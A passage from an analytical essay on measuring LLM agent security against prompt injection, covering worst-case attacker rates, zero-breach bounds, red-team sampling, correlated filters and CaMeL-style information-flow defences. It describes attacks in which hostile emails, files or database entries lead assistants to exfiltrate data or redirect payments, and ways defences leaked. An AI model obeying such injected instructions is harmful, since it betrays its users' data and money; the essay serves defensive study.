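But security can't depend only on ease in Pritchard's sense. The right 128-bit key differs from a wrong guess by only some zeros and ones, so in his sense guessing it is as easy as winning a lottery, yet engineers are right not to worry about it. *Three conceptions of risk* judges the modal account by how it handles uncertainty and change, which are part of most decisions under risk, and concludes that no theory of how people ought to decide should accept it.

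The modal account also has trouble with retries. Ebert and colleagues consider the inference that if two events each have a low risk, the risk that at least one of them happens is also low. This is a mistake if risk is probability, since a thousand small chances can add up to a large one. On the modal account it is valid, because the risk that at least one of several events happens equals the highest of their separate risks. An attacker who sent a company 1,000 hostile emails would then pose no more risk to it than one who sent only the most dangerous of them.

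Ebert and colleagues also object that, on the modal account, whatever is actually true could easily be true. If there is asbestos in a wall, the risk of asbestos is then as high as it can be, so nobody could call the risk low without assuming that there is no asbestos. Pritchard replies that we can judge how easily something could happen from the information we have, even if the actual risk turns out to be different.

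Willison's objection combines retries, which matter because small probabilities add up, with steering, which matters because an attacker may be able to cause a breach with a small change. Probability can express both if it measures how likely a particular determined attacker is to succeed, not the average over whatever emails arrive.

### A worst rate for attackers with a budget

The best reply to Willison is therefore to state a different rate. Let *C* be a class of attackers who each have at most a budget *t*, which covers their tries, money, preparation and access to copies of the system. The rate to state is the worst one in the class:

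ε = max over *A* in *C* of P(*A* causes a breach).

For example, the company might claim that nobody who sends at most 100 emails, after at most a month of practice on a copy of the assistant, has more than a 20% chance of causing a breach. The budget accounts for retries, and the maximum accounts for steering because it applies to the attacker who steers best. If such a rate is true and low enough, it is not a failing grade in Willison's sense. Cryptographers make claims of the same form.

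The average failure rate sets a minimum for the worst-case rate. An attacker who sends 100 hostile emails picked at random from the population that gave the 1 in 1,000 rate succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. So ε is at least about 9.5% for any class that includes this attacker, and it could be far higher.

A defender can choose the attacker budget to plan for by asking what a breach is worth to an attacker. Littlewood and colleagues noted that people already judged encryption informally by comparing the cost of getting at the data with its value. If the invoices are worth $5,000 to a thief, a claim that covers attackers who spend up to $50,000 covers anyone motivated by money. It doesn't cover someone with a grudge, or a foreign government that wants the data for another reason. Gaynor warns about companies that prepare carefully for amateurs and are then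 attacked by Russian military intelligence.

The harder problem is to say who is in *C*. If the company defines the class by method, for instance as everyone who uses one of 50 known techniques, it can test all 50, but the claim won't cover any new technique that an attacker invents. If it defines the class by budget alone, the claim covers methods that nobody has thought of yet, so no list of tests can cover them all.

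Anyone who relied on testing in Nasr and colleagues' study would have faced this problem. Attacks on MELON, one of the defences that depend on a secret, succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked. A worst rate based on the first attacker would have been too low for the second. Similarly, the contestants succeeded in scenarios where the automated attack failed, so a worst rate based on that attack alone would have been too low for human attackers in those scenarios.

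We can calculate the worst rate for a random PIN, and decades of public attempts to break a cipher support the worst rate claimed for it. The email assistant has neither kind of support, and attackers can send it any text they like. Nasr and colleagues say that a test of a defence can at most fail to show that the defence is broken. So a company that states a worst rate for its assistant is also predicting that no attacker within the budget will find a better attack than its testers did.

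## What a test can show about a small failure rate

Even if no attacker improves on the testers' attacks, the company has to infer its assistant's failure rate from a limited number of trials. Suppose the testers send 1,000 hostile emails and the assistant ignores them all. Its failure rate might be zero, but an assistant that obeys 1 in 1,000 hostile emails would also have a 37% chance of ignoring them all.

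### The bound from a test with no breaches

As before, if each trial independently has a probability *p* of a breach, a run of *n* trials without one has probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A large *p* would make such a run very unlikely, so after seeing one we can rule out every value of *p* that would have made it too unlikely. By convention, "too unlikely" means a chance below 5%. The largest value that we can't rule out solves

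(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Unless *n* is very small, this is close to 3/*n*. For the 1,000 emails it is about 0.3%, which is three times the invented assistant's true rate.

We can also turn the formula round and ask how many trials without a breach would support a given bound:

| Bound on the failure rate | Trials needed, with no breach |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
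| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 |

Supporting a bound of 1 in a million therefore takes about 3 million trials without a breach. If one breach occurs, the testers need more trials to support the same bound, about 4,740 instead of 2,995 for a bound of 1 in 1,000.

Statisticians call these bounds 95% upper confidence limits. If the true rate were above the limit, a run this long with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean the rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on what we had reason to believe before the test.

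### No successful attacks in 129 scenarios

In July 2026, Anthropic reported a test of Claude Opus 5 working in a web browser. Professional testers made ten attempts to attack it in each of 129 scenarios. Without additional safeguards, 3.7% of the attempts succeeded, and 11 scenarios had at least one success. After Anthropic switched on "auto mode", which combines its probes for hidden instructions with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, no attempt succeeded.

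If the scenarios were an independent random sample, the upper limit would be 1 − 0.05^(1/129), or about 2.3%. This is a limit on the share of scenarios in which an attacker with ten attempts would succeed.

Ten attempts at one scenario provide much less evidence than one attempt at each of ten scenarios, because if one attempt fails, the other nine probably will too. Without the safeguards, about 48 attempts succeeded, all of them in 11 scenarios, and successes were similarly concentrated in Anthropic's other tests. Counting all 1,290 attempts as separate trials would lower the limit to 0.23%, which is lower than the evidence supports.

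The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, was more optimistic than the test result justifies. If attackers could succeed in 1 scenario in 100, the test would still have had a 27% chance of finding no successful attacks. At 1 in 1,000, the chance would have been 88%, yet a product with that rate would have about 1,000 breaches in a million such scenarios. The article does explain that the result of zero holds only with auto mode on, and it recalls OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

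The test is much better evidence that the safeguards help. If the rate had stayed at 11 in 129, the chance of seeing no successful attacks would have been about 1 in 100,000. The safeguards also seem to account for most of the improvement. Attackers broke Claude Mythos 5 in 71 scenarios without them and in none with them. For the older Opus 4.8, the safeguards reduced the number from 81 to 1.

That single success raises the upper limit for Opus 4.8 to about 3.6%, compared with 2.3% for Opus 5. The difference between one success and none could easily be luck, so we can't tell from this test which model is safer with auto mode on, although Opus 5 did far better without it.

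### The limits that reliability engineers found

Engineers who build aircraft controls met this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. Those requirements led to their 1993 paper. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* argued that such requirements were often at or beyond the limit of what engineers could build, and even more often beyond what they could show a system had met.

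Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to demonstrate a very low failure rate by testing. They accepted that a program is either correct or incorrect, and that its failures look random only because its inputs vary. In their example, a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for about 10 billion hours on average before its first failure. Testing a single copy would therefore take more than 1.1 million years on average to produce a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

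They also considered whether engineers could save time by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

The arithmetic applies equally to security, but the long waiting time often doesn't. An aircraft's controls may process ten inputs a second, so a test at normal speed takes as long as the real use it represents. Butler and Finelli showed that a system with one input a month could be tested in 16 days if each trial took a tenth of a second. The email assistant is closer to this second case, because the firm that gets three hostile emails a year could send itself thousands in a day. The public challenge cost $500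 for 6,000 attempts. At that price, 3 million attempts would cost about $250,000, which a large company could afford.

A customer can also accept a higher failure rate. *Evaluation of Software Dependability* (Littlewood, 1996) describes the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency, which was originally required to have at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Because people doubted that anyone could demonstrate this, engineers reanalysed the safety of the whole reactor and found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough. By the formula above, that reduces the failure-free trials needed from about 30,000 to about 3,000.

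Littlewood's other concern was whether test inputs represent the ones a system will receive in use. This is the more serious limit for security, because a company can pay for 3 million trials but can't randomly sample the emails that attackers will write next year.

### Why attack tests are rarely random samples

Suppose a tester has 30 ideas for tricking the assistant and writes each one as 100 different emails. The assistant ignores all 3,000. If the emails are independent trials, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.1%. If the 100 versions of an idea always succeed or fail together, the tester has run only 30 trials, and the limit is 9.5%. The right limit is probably somewhere between the two, but we can't work out where from the number of emails alone.

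Automated attackers make this problem worse. Developers often train a language model to write prompt injections by rewarding it for each one that works, and then train the model they want to protect on the successful attacks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, compared two such attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both attacked a small model called Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. He and colleagues trained one copy of the model on each collection of successful attacks, then tried three other attack methods on both copies. The last row gives the result for whichever method did best:

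| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks breached at least once | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks breached after training | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence, though with only 40 test tasks, some of that gap may be luck. He and colleagues repeated the comparison in three other settings, with another model or another kind of training. The PISmith collection did worse in two and better in one, but never by more than two tasks. The experiment shows that collecting more attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence, but it doesn't show that doing so usually makes the defence worse.

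He et al. think the attackers kept reusing a few tricks, such as telling the model that the user's task was already finished. Both attackers were designed to produce varied attacks, but their designers measured variety by wording, so RL-Hammer could meet that goal by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

To measure how varied the techniques were, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack worked and grouped the descriptions into recurring techniques. Another language model then scored, from 0 to 1, how well those techniques explained attacks from a separate source. For attacks on Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's collection of techniques levelled off at about 0.2, while PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine stages. When He and colleagues rewarded their own attacker for finding new techniques, its score reached about 0.6. According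 to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, nobody has checked the grader against human judgment, so these scores are better for comparing collections than for estimating what share of possible techniques each one covers.

*AutoPI* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier work, most of which trained attackers to succeed often and with few queries, without explicitly aiming for varied techniques. Google rewards new techniques when it tests Gemini 4, according to *AutoPI*, but has not published how it divides attacks into techniques or how many techniques its tests cover.

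The measured rate also depends on which tasks and attacks the testers choose. According to Help Net Security, He and colleagues picked their 40 test tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them when the model had no defence, so their 47.5% is probably too high for ordinary tasks. Anthropic's browser test was also harsher than ordinary browsing, because the model would always see the attack, whereas in real use it might never open the page that contains one. In the coding test, however, the automated attacker had practised on earlier models, so it may have missed weaknesses specific to Opus 5.

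The choice of attacks can favour one model over another, because a model will do worse against attacks that people developed on it. Anthropic warns that on its prompt injection benchmark, the results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro are not comparable with those for other models, since contestants found the attacks while working against that model.

A person or a program then has to decide whether each attack succeeded. Suppose an automated judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases as breaches and misses 10% of real breaches. If an assistant fails once in 1,000 trials, there are 100 real breaches in 100,000 trials. The judge flags 90 of them and 999 harmless cases, so the measured failure rate is 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate of 0.1%.

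Missed breaches are more dangerous when a test reports none. If a judge misses 20% of breaches at random, the upper limit on the breach rate after 129 scenarios with no reported breach is 2.9% instead of 2.3%. If it misses every breach of one kind, for example because it checks outgoing emails but not the web addresses that the assistant opens, more trials won't reveal the mistake. Anthropic's browser test used a program inside each scenario to check whether the attack had succeeded. This is generally more dependable than having a language model judge, provided that the program checks the places where a breach would show.

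Finally, developers may use test results to improve the defence. Suppose the assistant obeys three of 3,000 hostile emails, and the company retrains it until it ignores all 3,000. The company can't claim an upper limit of 0.1% from this, because it adjusted the assistant to those emails. It needs to test the retrained assistant on 3,000 new ones. Butler and Finelli treated a test as evidence about the final version of a program only if nobody had corrected the program in response to that test.

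Choosing between defences has the same effect, even without retraining. Suppose a company tries 20 filters on the same 129 scenarios, and attackers could break each filter in 2% of all scenarios. Each filter has a 7% chance of passing the test without a breach. If the results are independent, there is a 78% chance that at least one filter will pass, and the company would probably choose that one. Anthropic kept its 129 scenarios out of the models' training, but it hasn't said how often its engineers ran the test while designing the safeguards.

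### Learning from attacks that almost worked

A count of zero breaches doesn't show how much closer some failed attacks came to succeeding than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this difference by estimating, for each query *x*, the probability *p*(*x*) that the model responds in the unwanted way. A query with *p*(*x*) = 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly fail on a single try, but it is stronger evidence of danger than a query with a probability of 1 in a billion.

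Their method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the worst flood in a century. They convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log *p*(*x*)),

and assume that for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ falls along a straight line:

log P(score > ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, with *a* negative.

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of *n* queries, they set the share of scores above ψ equal to 1/*n*, solve for ψ and convert it back to a probability.

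In this model, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log *p* by the same factor. Suppose the worst hostile email in a typical batch of 100 has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of working, and the worst in a batch of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it keeps falling by a third, we get:

| Hostile emails | Chance that the worst one works |
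|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

A test of 1,000 emails, tried once each, would probably have found nothing.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base models, using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. But the misses could be large, with an average error of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50.

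To save computation, Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer, which may differ from the chance that the model gives any useful instructions. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest. Above all, the method assumes that queries in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, and Jones and colleagues restricted it to attackers who do not adapt. It can forecast what happens when people send many more attacks of the same kind, but not what happens with a different kind of attack, which might succeed with probability near 1 on the first try.

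### Random conversations and ranges of belief

*How catastrophic is your LLM?* describes C3LLM, a method that avoids one of the usual problems by making the sample random. It arranges prompts in a network and links those with related meanings. A program then draws conversations at random in one of three ways. It can pick prompts independently, follow links from one related prompt to the next, or choose each step in light of the earlier ones to steer towards a harmful request. A judge based on ChatGPT classifies which replies are catastrophic.

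The study's results are analyzed with the Clopper–Pearson method, which extends the reasoning behind the zero-breach bound to any number of breaches. It gives a lower limit as well as an upper one by ruling out rates so low that the observed number of breaches would have been too unlikely. For conversations about cybercrime, the lower limit for DeepSeek-R1 was above 70% with one way of sampling conversations. Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier did better than the other models in the study.

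A program draws the conversations from a population the researchers defined, so these limits don't rely on an assumption about random sampling. They still require a reliable judge, and they apply only to conversations in the network. As with any benchmark, an attacker can do at least as well as the average draw, and may do far better with prompts from outside the network, so the lower limit is more useful to a security engineer than the upper one.

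*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* addresses a different difficulty, the choice of a starting belief. Its method, HIP-LLM, applies Bayes' rule to a range of starting beliefs instead of one, and gives the resulting range of conclusions.

Two reviewers of the browser safeguards can correctly update on the same test and still disagree about the risk. Before the test, one reviewer's opinion is roughly equivalent to having seen 1 breach in 1,000 scenarios, and the other's to having seen 2 in 20. After 129 scenarios without a breach, the first expects a breach in the next scenario with probability 1 in 1,129, and the second with probability 2 in 149. If we represent their opinions with beta distributions, the usual choice for an unknown rate, the first reviewer gives a 92% chance of no breach in the next 100 scenarios, and the second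 gives 36%. A report that gave only one of these figures would hide how much it depended on the reviewer's initial opinion.

HIP-LLM also groups related tasks, so that results on Python programming affect what we expect for C++ programming but not for legal questions. It weights each group by how often users are expected to need it. A company could group hostile emails this way, by trick or by type of document, but it would have to guess the weights. Attackers would then change them by concentrating on whatever worked.

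The paper doesn't claim that its method measures security, which it says would require analyzing malicious attackers. It also assumes that every task starts in a fresh session and doesn't depend on earlier ones. This excludes agents that carry memory between tasks, such as an email assistant that remembers last week's messages.

### Checking a measure against systems in use

These methods could all be statistically sound and still give the wrong rate for a system in use. *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (Verendel, 2009) surveyed 90 papers on measuring security, published between 1981 and 2008, and found little evidence that the measures described the security of systems in operation. Many of the papers borrowed assumptions from fields such as reliability theory and economics without checking whether those assumptions held for attackers.

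The newer work only partly answers this criticism. Jones and colleagues went beyond theory by comparing their forecasts with results from much larger samples. But they generated the larger samples with the same instructions as the smaller ones, so they tested the extrapolation and not whether the queries resembled those of real users. The study by He and colleagues went further by testing defences on tasks and attack methods not used in training, and found that success on the training tasks and attacks poorly predicted success on the new ones.

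A company could run a stronger check by publishing a predicted rate before release and comparing it with the breaches that follow. But it would have to find those breaches, and someone whose assistant has quietly forwarded an invoice may never notice. Paying outsiders to attack the live product gives a more complete count, because they have a reason to report their successes. Anthropic had published such results for earlier models, but was still setting up the programme for Opus 5 when it reported the 129 scenarios.

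## Combining parts that can fail with rules that do not vary

Even a well-measured failure rate describes only one component, and engineers build systems out of many. A sequence of a hundred steps always works if every step always works, but if each step works 99% of the time, the sequence could work anywhere from 99% of the time to never, depending on how often the failures happen together. Many engineers object to rates because they make it hard to work out how reliable the whole system is.

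### A foundation that works most of the time

Christodorescu and colleagues make this objection about the trusted computing base, which they define as the components or assumptions that an attacker cannot influence. A traditional example is the no-execute bit, which marks a region of memory so that the processor never runs its contents as instructions. An attacker who writes a program into that region can't run it, and designers of other defences can rely on this. In an AI agent, the language model often becomes part of the base, because it decides which instructions to follow. Christodorescu and colleagues ask readers to imagine building a memory defence on a no-execute bit that works only with some probability.

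Besides the risk that attackers will exploit a model's occasional wrong decisions about access, they give two more reasons why this undermines security. The first is that nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy, although people have proved this for some ordinary software. The second is that attackers can search efficiently for inputs that look harmless but cause a violation, because a model computes with continuous quantities instead of a fixed set of instructions. They call building provable defences on such a model "challenging—perhaps impossible".

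The reason about searching seems the most important. Engineers already build on ciphers that nobody has proved secure and on memory tags that an attacker may guess. But anyone who writes text for a language model to read can change the probability that it fails. Christodorescu and colleagues' definition excludes such a model from the trusted computing base, and would do so even if the model always gave the same answer to the same input.

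### Two filters and a chain of steps

Suppose the company puts two filters in front of its email assistant, and each misses 1% of hostile emails. If the misses are independent, both filters miss 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. If both miss the same emails, the second filter adds nothing and the joint rate is 1%. Between these extremes, for two filters with the same miss rate *p* and a correlation ρ between their misses, the joint rate is

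*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

| Correlation between misses | Hostile emails that both filters miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 0.51% |
| 1 | 1% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the joint failure rate eleven times as high as it would be if failures were independent. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) expect language models that check each other's work to fail together, because they may share training data, prompts or a common design. In their system, a panel of deliberately different models reviews each proposed change to a company's cloud computers. In their tests, a single model approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, while the panel approved 0.3%. This is only modest evidence that diversity helps, because He and Yu created both the system and the test scenarios.

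The correlation between two filters' failures also depends on which emails they receive. The filters might fail independently on last year's attacks, but an attacker who can test against both will keep rewriting an email until it passes both.

For a chain of steps, where any failure spoils the result, we can add up the failure probabilities:

P(at least one step fails) ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ.

If each step of a ten-step task fails in one of 1,000 runs, at most ten runs contain a failure, and fewer do if some of the failures fall in the same run. So ten steps that each fail 0.1% of the time give a chain that fails at most 1% of the time, whether or not the failures are related. This bound gets weaker with every added step. For a hundred steps that each fail 1% of the time, it reaches 100% and is no longer useful.

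### A worst case without independence

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* applies similar reasoning to everything an agent does with its files. In its main example, an agent uses a redaction tool to remove sensitive details from one file, adds the contents of a second file and sends the result to a supplier. There is a 90% chance that the first file is sensitive, a 10% chance that the tool fails, and a 20% chance that the second file is sensitive.

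The first file causes a leak only if it is sensitive and the tool also fails. The probability of both can't exceed the smaller of the two figures, 10%. The second file adds at most 20%, so the worst case is 30%. If we assumed independence, we would get

1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.1) × (1 − 0.2) = 27.2%.

A company that blocks actions with a risk of 30% or more would then let this one through. The error can be much larger. If an agent runs the same redaction tool twice on the same file, and each run fails with probability *p*, assuming independence gives a probability of *p*² that both runs fail. But a tool that misses a name once will miss it again, so the true probability is still *p*.

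For longer runs, the method finds the largest probability of a leak over every joint distribution that agrees with the known figures. An exact calculation must consider 2^*n* combinations of *n* yes-or-no facts, such as whether a certain file is sensitive. To save time, the method tracks only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. The paper proves that this shortcut can overstate the worst case but never understate it.

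In a test on recorded command-line tasks, with a limit of 20% on the risk, the method blocked every run whose exact worst case was above the limit. A simulation that assumed independence blocked only 60% of those runs. The researchers chose the input probabilities at random, so the test checks the calculation and not whether the method would stop real leaks. On very long runs, the bound can approach 100% even when every individual probability is small.

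The method accounts for failures that happen together, but it also assumes that attackers can't affect how often the tools fail. The paper offers two ways to justify this assumption: the tools may receive inputs only from trusted sources, or they may be robust to anything an attacker can do to their inputs. A filter that reads strangers' emails doesn't meet the first condition, and the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues make it hard to believe that current filters meet the second.

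### Taking away one of three capabilities

Another approach is to accept that the model will sometimes obey an attacker and ensure that this does little harm. In a hypothetical example from Willison, a stranger emails an assistant and tells it to forward the user's password reset emails and then delete them. The attack needs three capabilities, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta, and the assistant has them all. It can search the user's private messages, it reads untrusted content from strangers, and it can send data out in its replies.

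If the company removes any one of these capabilities, this kind of theft becomes impossible, however easily the model can be tricked. An assistant without access to old messages can't leak the invoices in them, and the attack can't reach an assistant that never reads outside mail. Willison thinks the easiest capability to remove is usually the ability to send data out. But the assistant may be able to do that without sending an email. If it can load an image from the web, it can put stolen data into the image's address, and the attacker's server receives the data when the image loads.

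Security specialists at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, give similar advice. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, they recommend that no component have all three capabilities. They also say the model should never serve as the security control, and they want a separate program to check every action an agent tries to take and refuse any that the rules don't expressly allow.

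The trifecta is about data theft, so removing one capability doesn't prevent every other kind of harm. An assistant with no way to send data out could still delete messages or change the accountant's address in the address book. It also couldn't send email, which most people want an email assistant to do.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind described in 2025, lets an agent keep all three capabilities but controls how data moves between them. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the March invoice to the address in the accountant's last email. A language model turns the request into a short program, such as:

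```
mail = get_last_email(sender="accountant")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the address", mail)
send_email(to=address, attachment=find_file("March invoice"))
```

The model that writes this program receives the user's request but not the email. A second, "quarantined" model reads the email but has no tools and can only return a value. Ordinary software called an interpreter then carries out the program's steps one by one. If the email contains an instruction to delete all messages, the instruction has no effect on the program, which contains no step that deletes anything.

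Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he proposed this much himself in 2023, and that the DeepMind researchers found a flaw in it. The attacker can't add a step but can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, so that the invoice goes to the attacker.

CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a rule. The rule for sending mail might require a trusted recipient. Since `address` came from an email, the interpreter sends the invoice only if the address is already known. Otherwise it refuses or asks the user. Willison calls CaMeL the first defence against prompt injection he has seen that claims to provide strong guarantees.

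In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) proved a computer-checked theorem about agents of this general type. They designed a small programming language in which every value has a label, and showed that the language satisfies a probabilistic version of noninterference. Roughly, changing the secret inputs doesn't change the probabilities of what an outsider sees, apart from whether the program finishes. The same holds for untrusted inputs and trusted results, except where a program deliberately declares untrusted data safe to use.

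The proof treats the language model as an unknown source of random answers, so it doesn't depend on the model resisting attacks. This is probably the best reply to Christodorescu and colleagues' doubt that engineers can build provable defences on a language model, because engineers can still build some into the system around it.

### Security and usefulness in tests

CaMeL's designers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with prompt injections hidden in the data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the result as nearly all attacks eliminated, with comparable performance on the tasks. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models, with and without its rules about labels:

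| Model and setting | Tasks completed when not under attack | Successful attacks in completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, rules off | 32 of 48 (67%) | 1 of 240 |
| MiMo-v2.5, rules off | 34 of 48 (71%) | 4 of 382 |
| GPT-5.2, rules on | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, rules on | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 357 |

With the rules on, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only about half as many tasks. The 48 runs cover only 16 different tasks, each done three times, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. Garby and colleagues also cite another group's test on workplace chat tasks, in which CaMeL with its rules on completed 7 of 21. "Comparable performance" therefore seems too generous a description of CaMeL with its rules on.

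Many attacks failed even with the rules off, because the plan was already fixed. In about two thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed an action that the user's task would never involve. But in one task the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The model sometimes wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file, which gave control back to whoever wrote the file.

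Fixing the plan in advance makes agents less likely to complete their tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without any rules about labels in systems of several cooperating agents. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, the success rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest. A model that writes its whole program before seeing any data has to get the data's format right in advance, and can't change its approach when something unexpected turns up. Stronger models seem to work better under these limits.

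### What the company can claim about its assistant

The company could begin with a simpler rule than CaMeL's, under which its mail server delivers the email assistant's messages only to addresses on a list that staff maintain and the assistant can't edit. The company could then make a binary claim that no mail from the assistant goes to an unlisted address. This claim would hold for every email an attacker could write, even if a new version of the model obeyed every hostile email it read, so the company wouldn't have to measure the failure rate again to support it.

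The claim depends on assumptions much like those for Anderson's reference monitor. All of the assistant's mail must go through the check, including copies and automatic forwarding, and only the staff may change the list. The server's code must also read addresses correctly. These are ordinary programming problems that engineers can inspect and test.

Other properties of the assistant remain rates:

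| What could go wrong | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| The assistant sends mail to an address that is not on the list | Binary |
| The assistant sends an invoice to the wrong person on the list | Rate |
| A hostile email makes a summary misleading | Rate |
| The user wrongly approves a new address | Rate |

A misleading summary may do as much harm as a leaked invoice. Suppose a hostile email makes the assistant report that a supplier has changed its bank account. The user then pays the thief, even though the assistant has sent nothing to anyone.

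Garby and colleagues found this kind of harm in tests of their own agent, which attackers defeated in only 2 of 1,296 runs. In both runs, the user asked the agent to make the payment described in a text file, and the agent followed that instruction after the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. A rule against making payments based on files would have blocked both the attack and the user's legitimate payments. CaMeL's designers reported a successful attack of the same kind and considered it outside what their system was meant to prevent.

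The last row of the table matters if the company lets users approve addresses that aren't on the list. If the assistant obeys 1 in 1,000 hostile emails, and users wrongly approve 1 in 50 of the requests that result, then 1 hostile email in 50,000 causes a leak. But the company has to measure the 1 in 50 on requests that hostile emails produce, because an attacker may choose an address that looks almost exactly like a supplier's. If users approve every such request, the leak rate is back to 1 in 1,000. Willison passes on a warning from CaMeL's designers that people who constantly have to approve actions may start to say yes to everything.

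The company also can't estimate the remaining risk by counting how many of today's hostile emails ask for mail to be sent to an outside address. Attackers who learn about the list will switch to something the rules permit.

### Rules that are incomplete or wrong

A rule that always gives the same decision can be wrong every time. If the list of approved addresses includes that of a supplier whose mailbox a thief controls, the server will deliver every invoice the assistant sends there.

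CaMeL's interpreter has had mistakes. It marks a value as secret when a step that depends on a secret changes that value. Garby and colleagues show that a program can also reveal a secret by leaving a value unchanged. For example, a variable might keep its original value only if the user's bank balance is high. Because no step changed the variable, CaMeL doesn't mark it as secret, and its rules let the program use it to decide whether to send an email. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL treated untrusted text as trusted once it was inserted into a longer piece of text. None of the attacks in their banking tests succeeded against CaMeL's rules, but a benchmark of fixed attacks may never exploit such mistakes. Programmers can fix them, as they fix mistakes in the use of parameterised queries.

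Some policies are also hard to express as a check on a single action. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLoT* that CaMeL checks each action just before it happens and has no natural way to state a requirement about the whole run, such as that an agent must resolve or escalate a security incident before it finishes. Before a program runs, their extension checks such requirements against every path the program could take. It allows for any number of loop repetitions, so it may reject some safe programs.

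Someone also has to choose the right rule for each task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on one issue in a software project. The agent needs permission to write in one comment box and nothing else, but the user's next request may need different permissions. If a language model chooses the permissions after reading untrusted text, attackers can influence its choice, even if the server enforces the permissions perfectly.

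Binary properties also don't always combine as easily as the hundred reliable steps did. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without additional rules. One agent read a database of job applicants, another coordinated the work, and the last sent messages. The user asked the system to send a summary to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent handled the summary as untrusted data, but then included it in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it sent the summary to both Julie and the attacker.

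Each agent had kept to a plan based only on the instructions it was supposed to trust, but the system as a whole had not. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this can happen in any such hierarchy of agents where a tool returns untrusted data. Their fix gives the agents separate channels for instructions and data, and an interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instructions.

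In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. Attacks on one model, GPT-5.5, never succeeded in 949 cases, even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may reflect the attacks more than the model. A better reason than the test results to trust the repaired system is their argument that untrusted text can no longer reach an agent's instructions, provided the interpreter works correctly.

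## What an assurance claim that states a rate must contain

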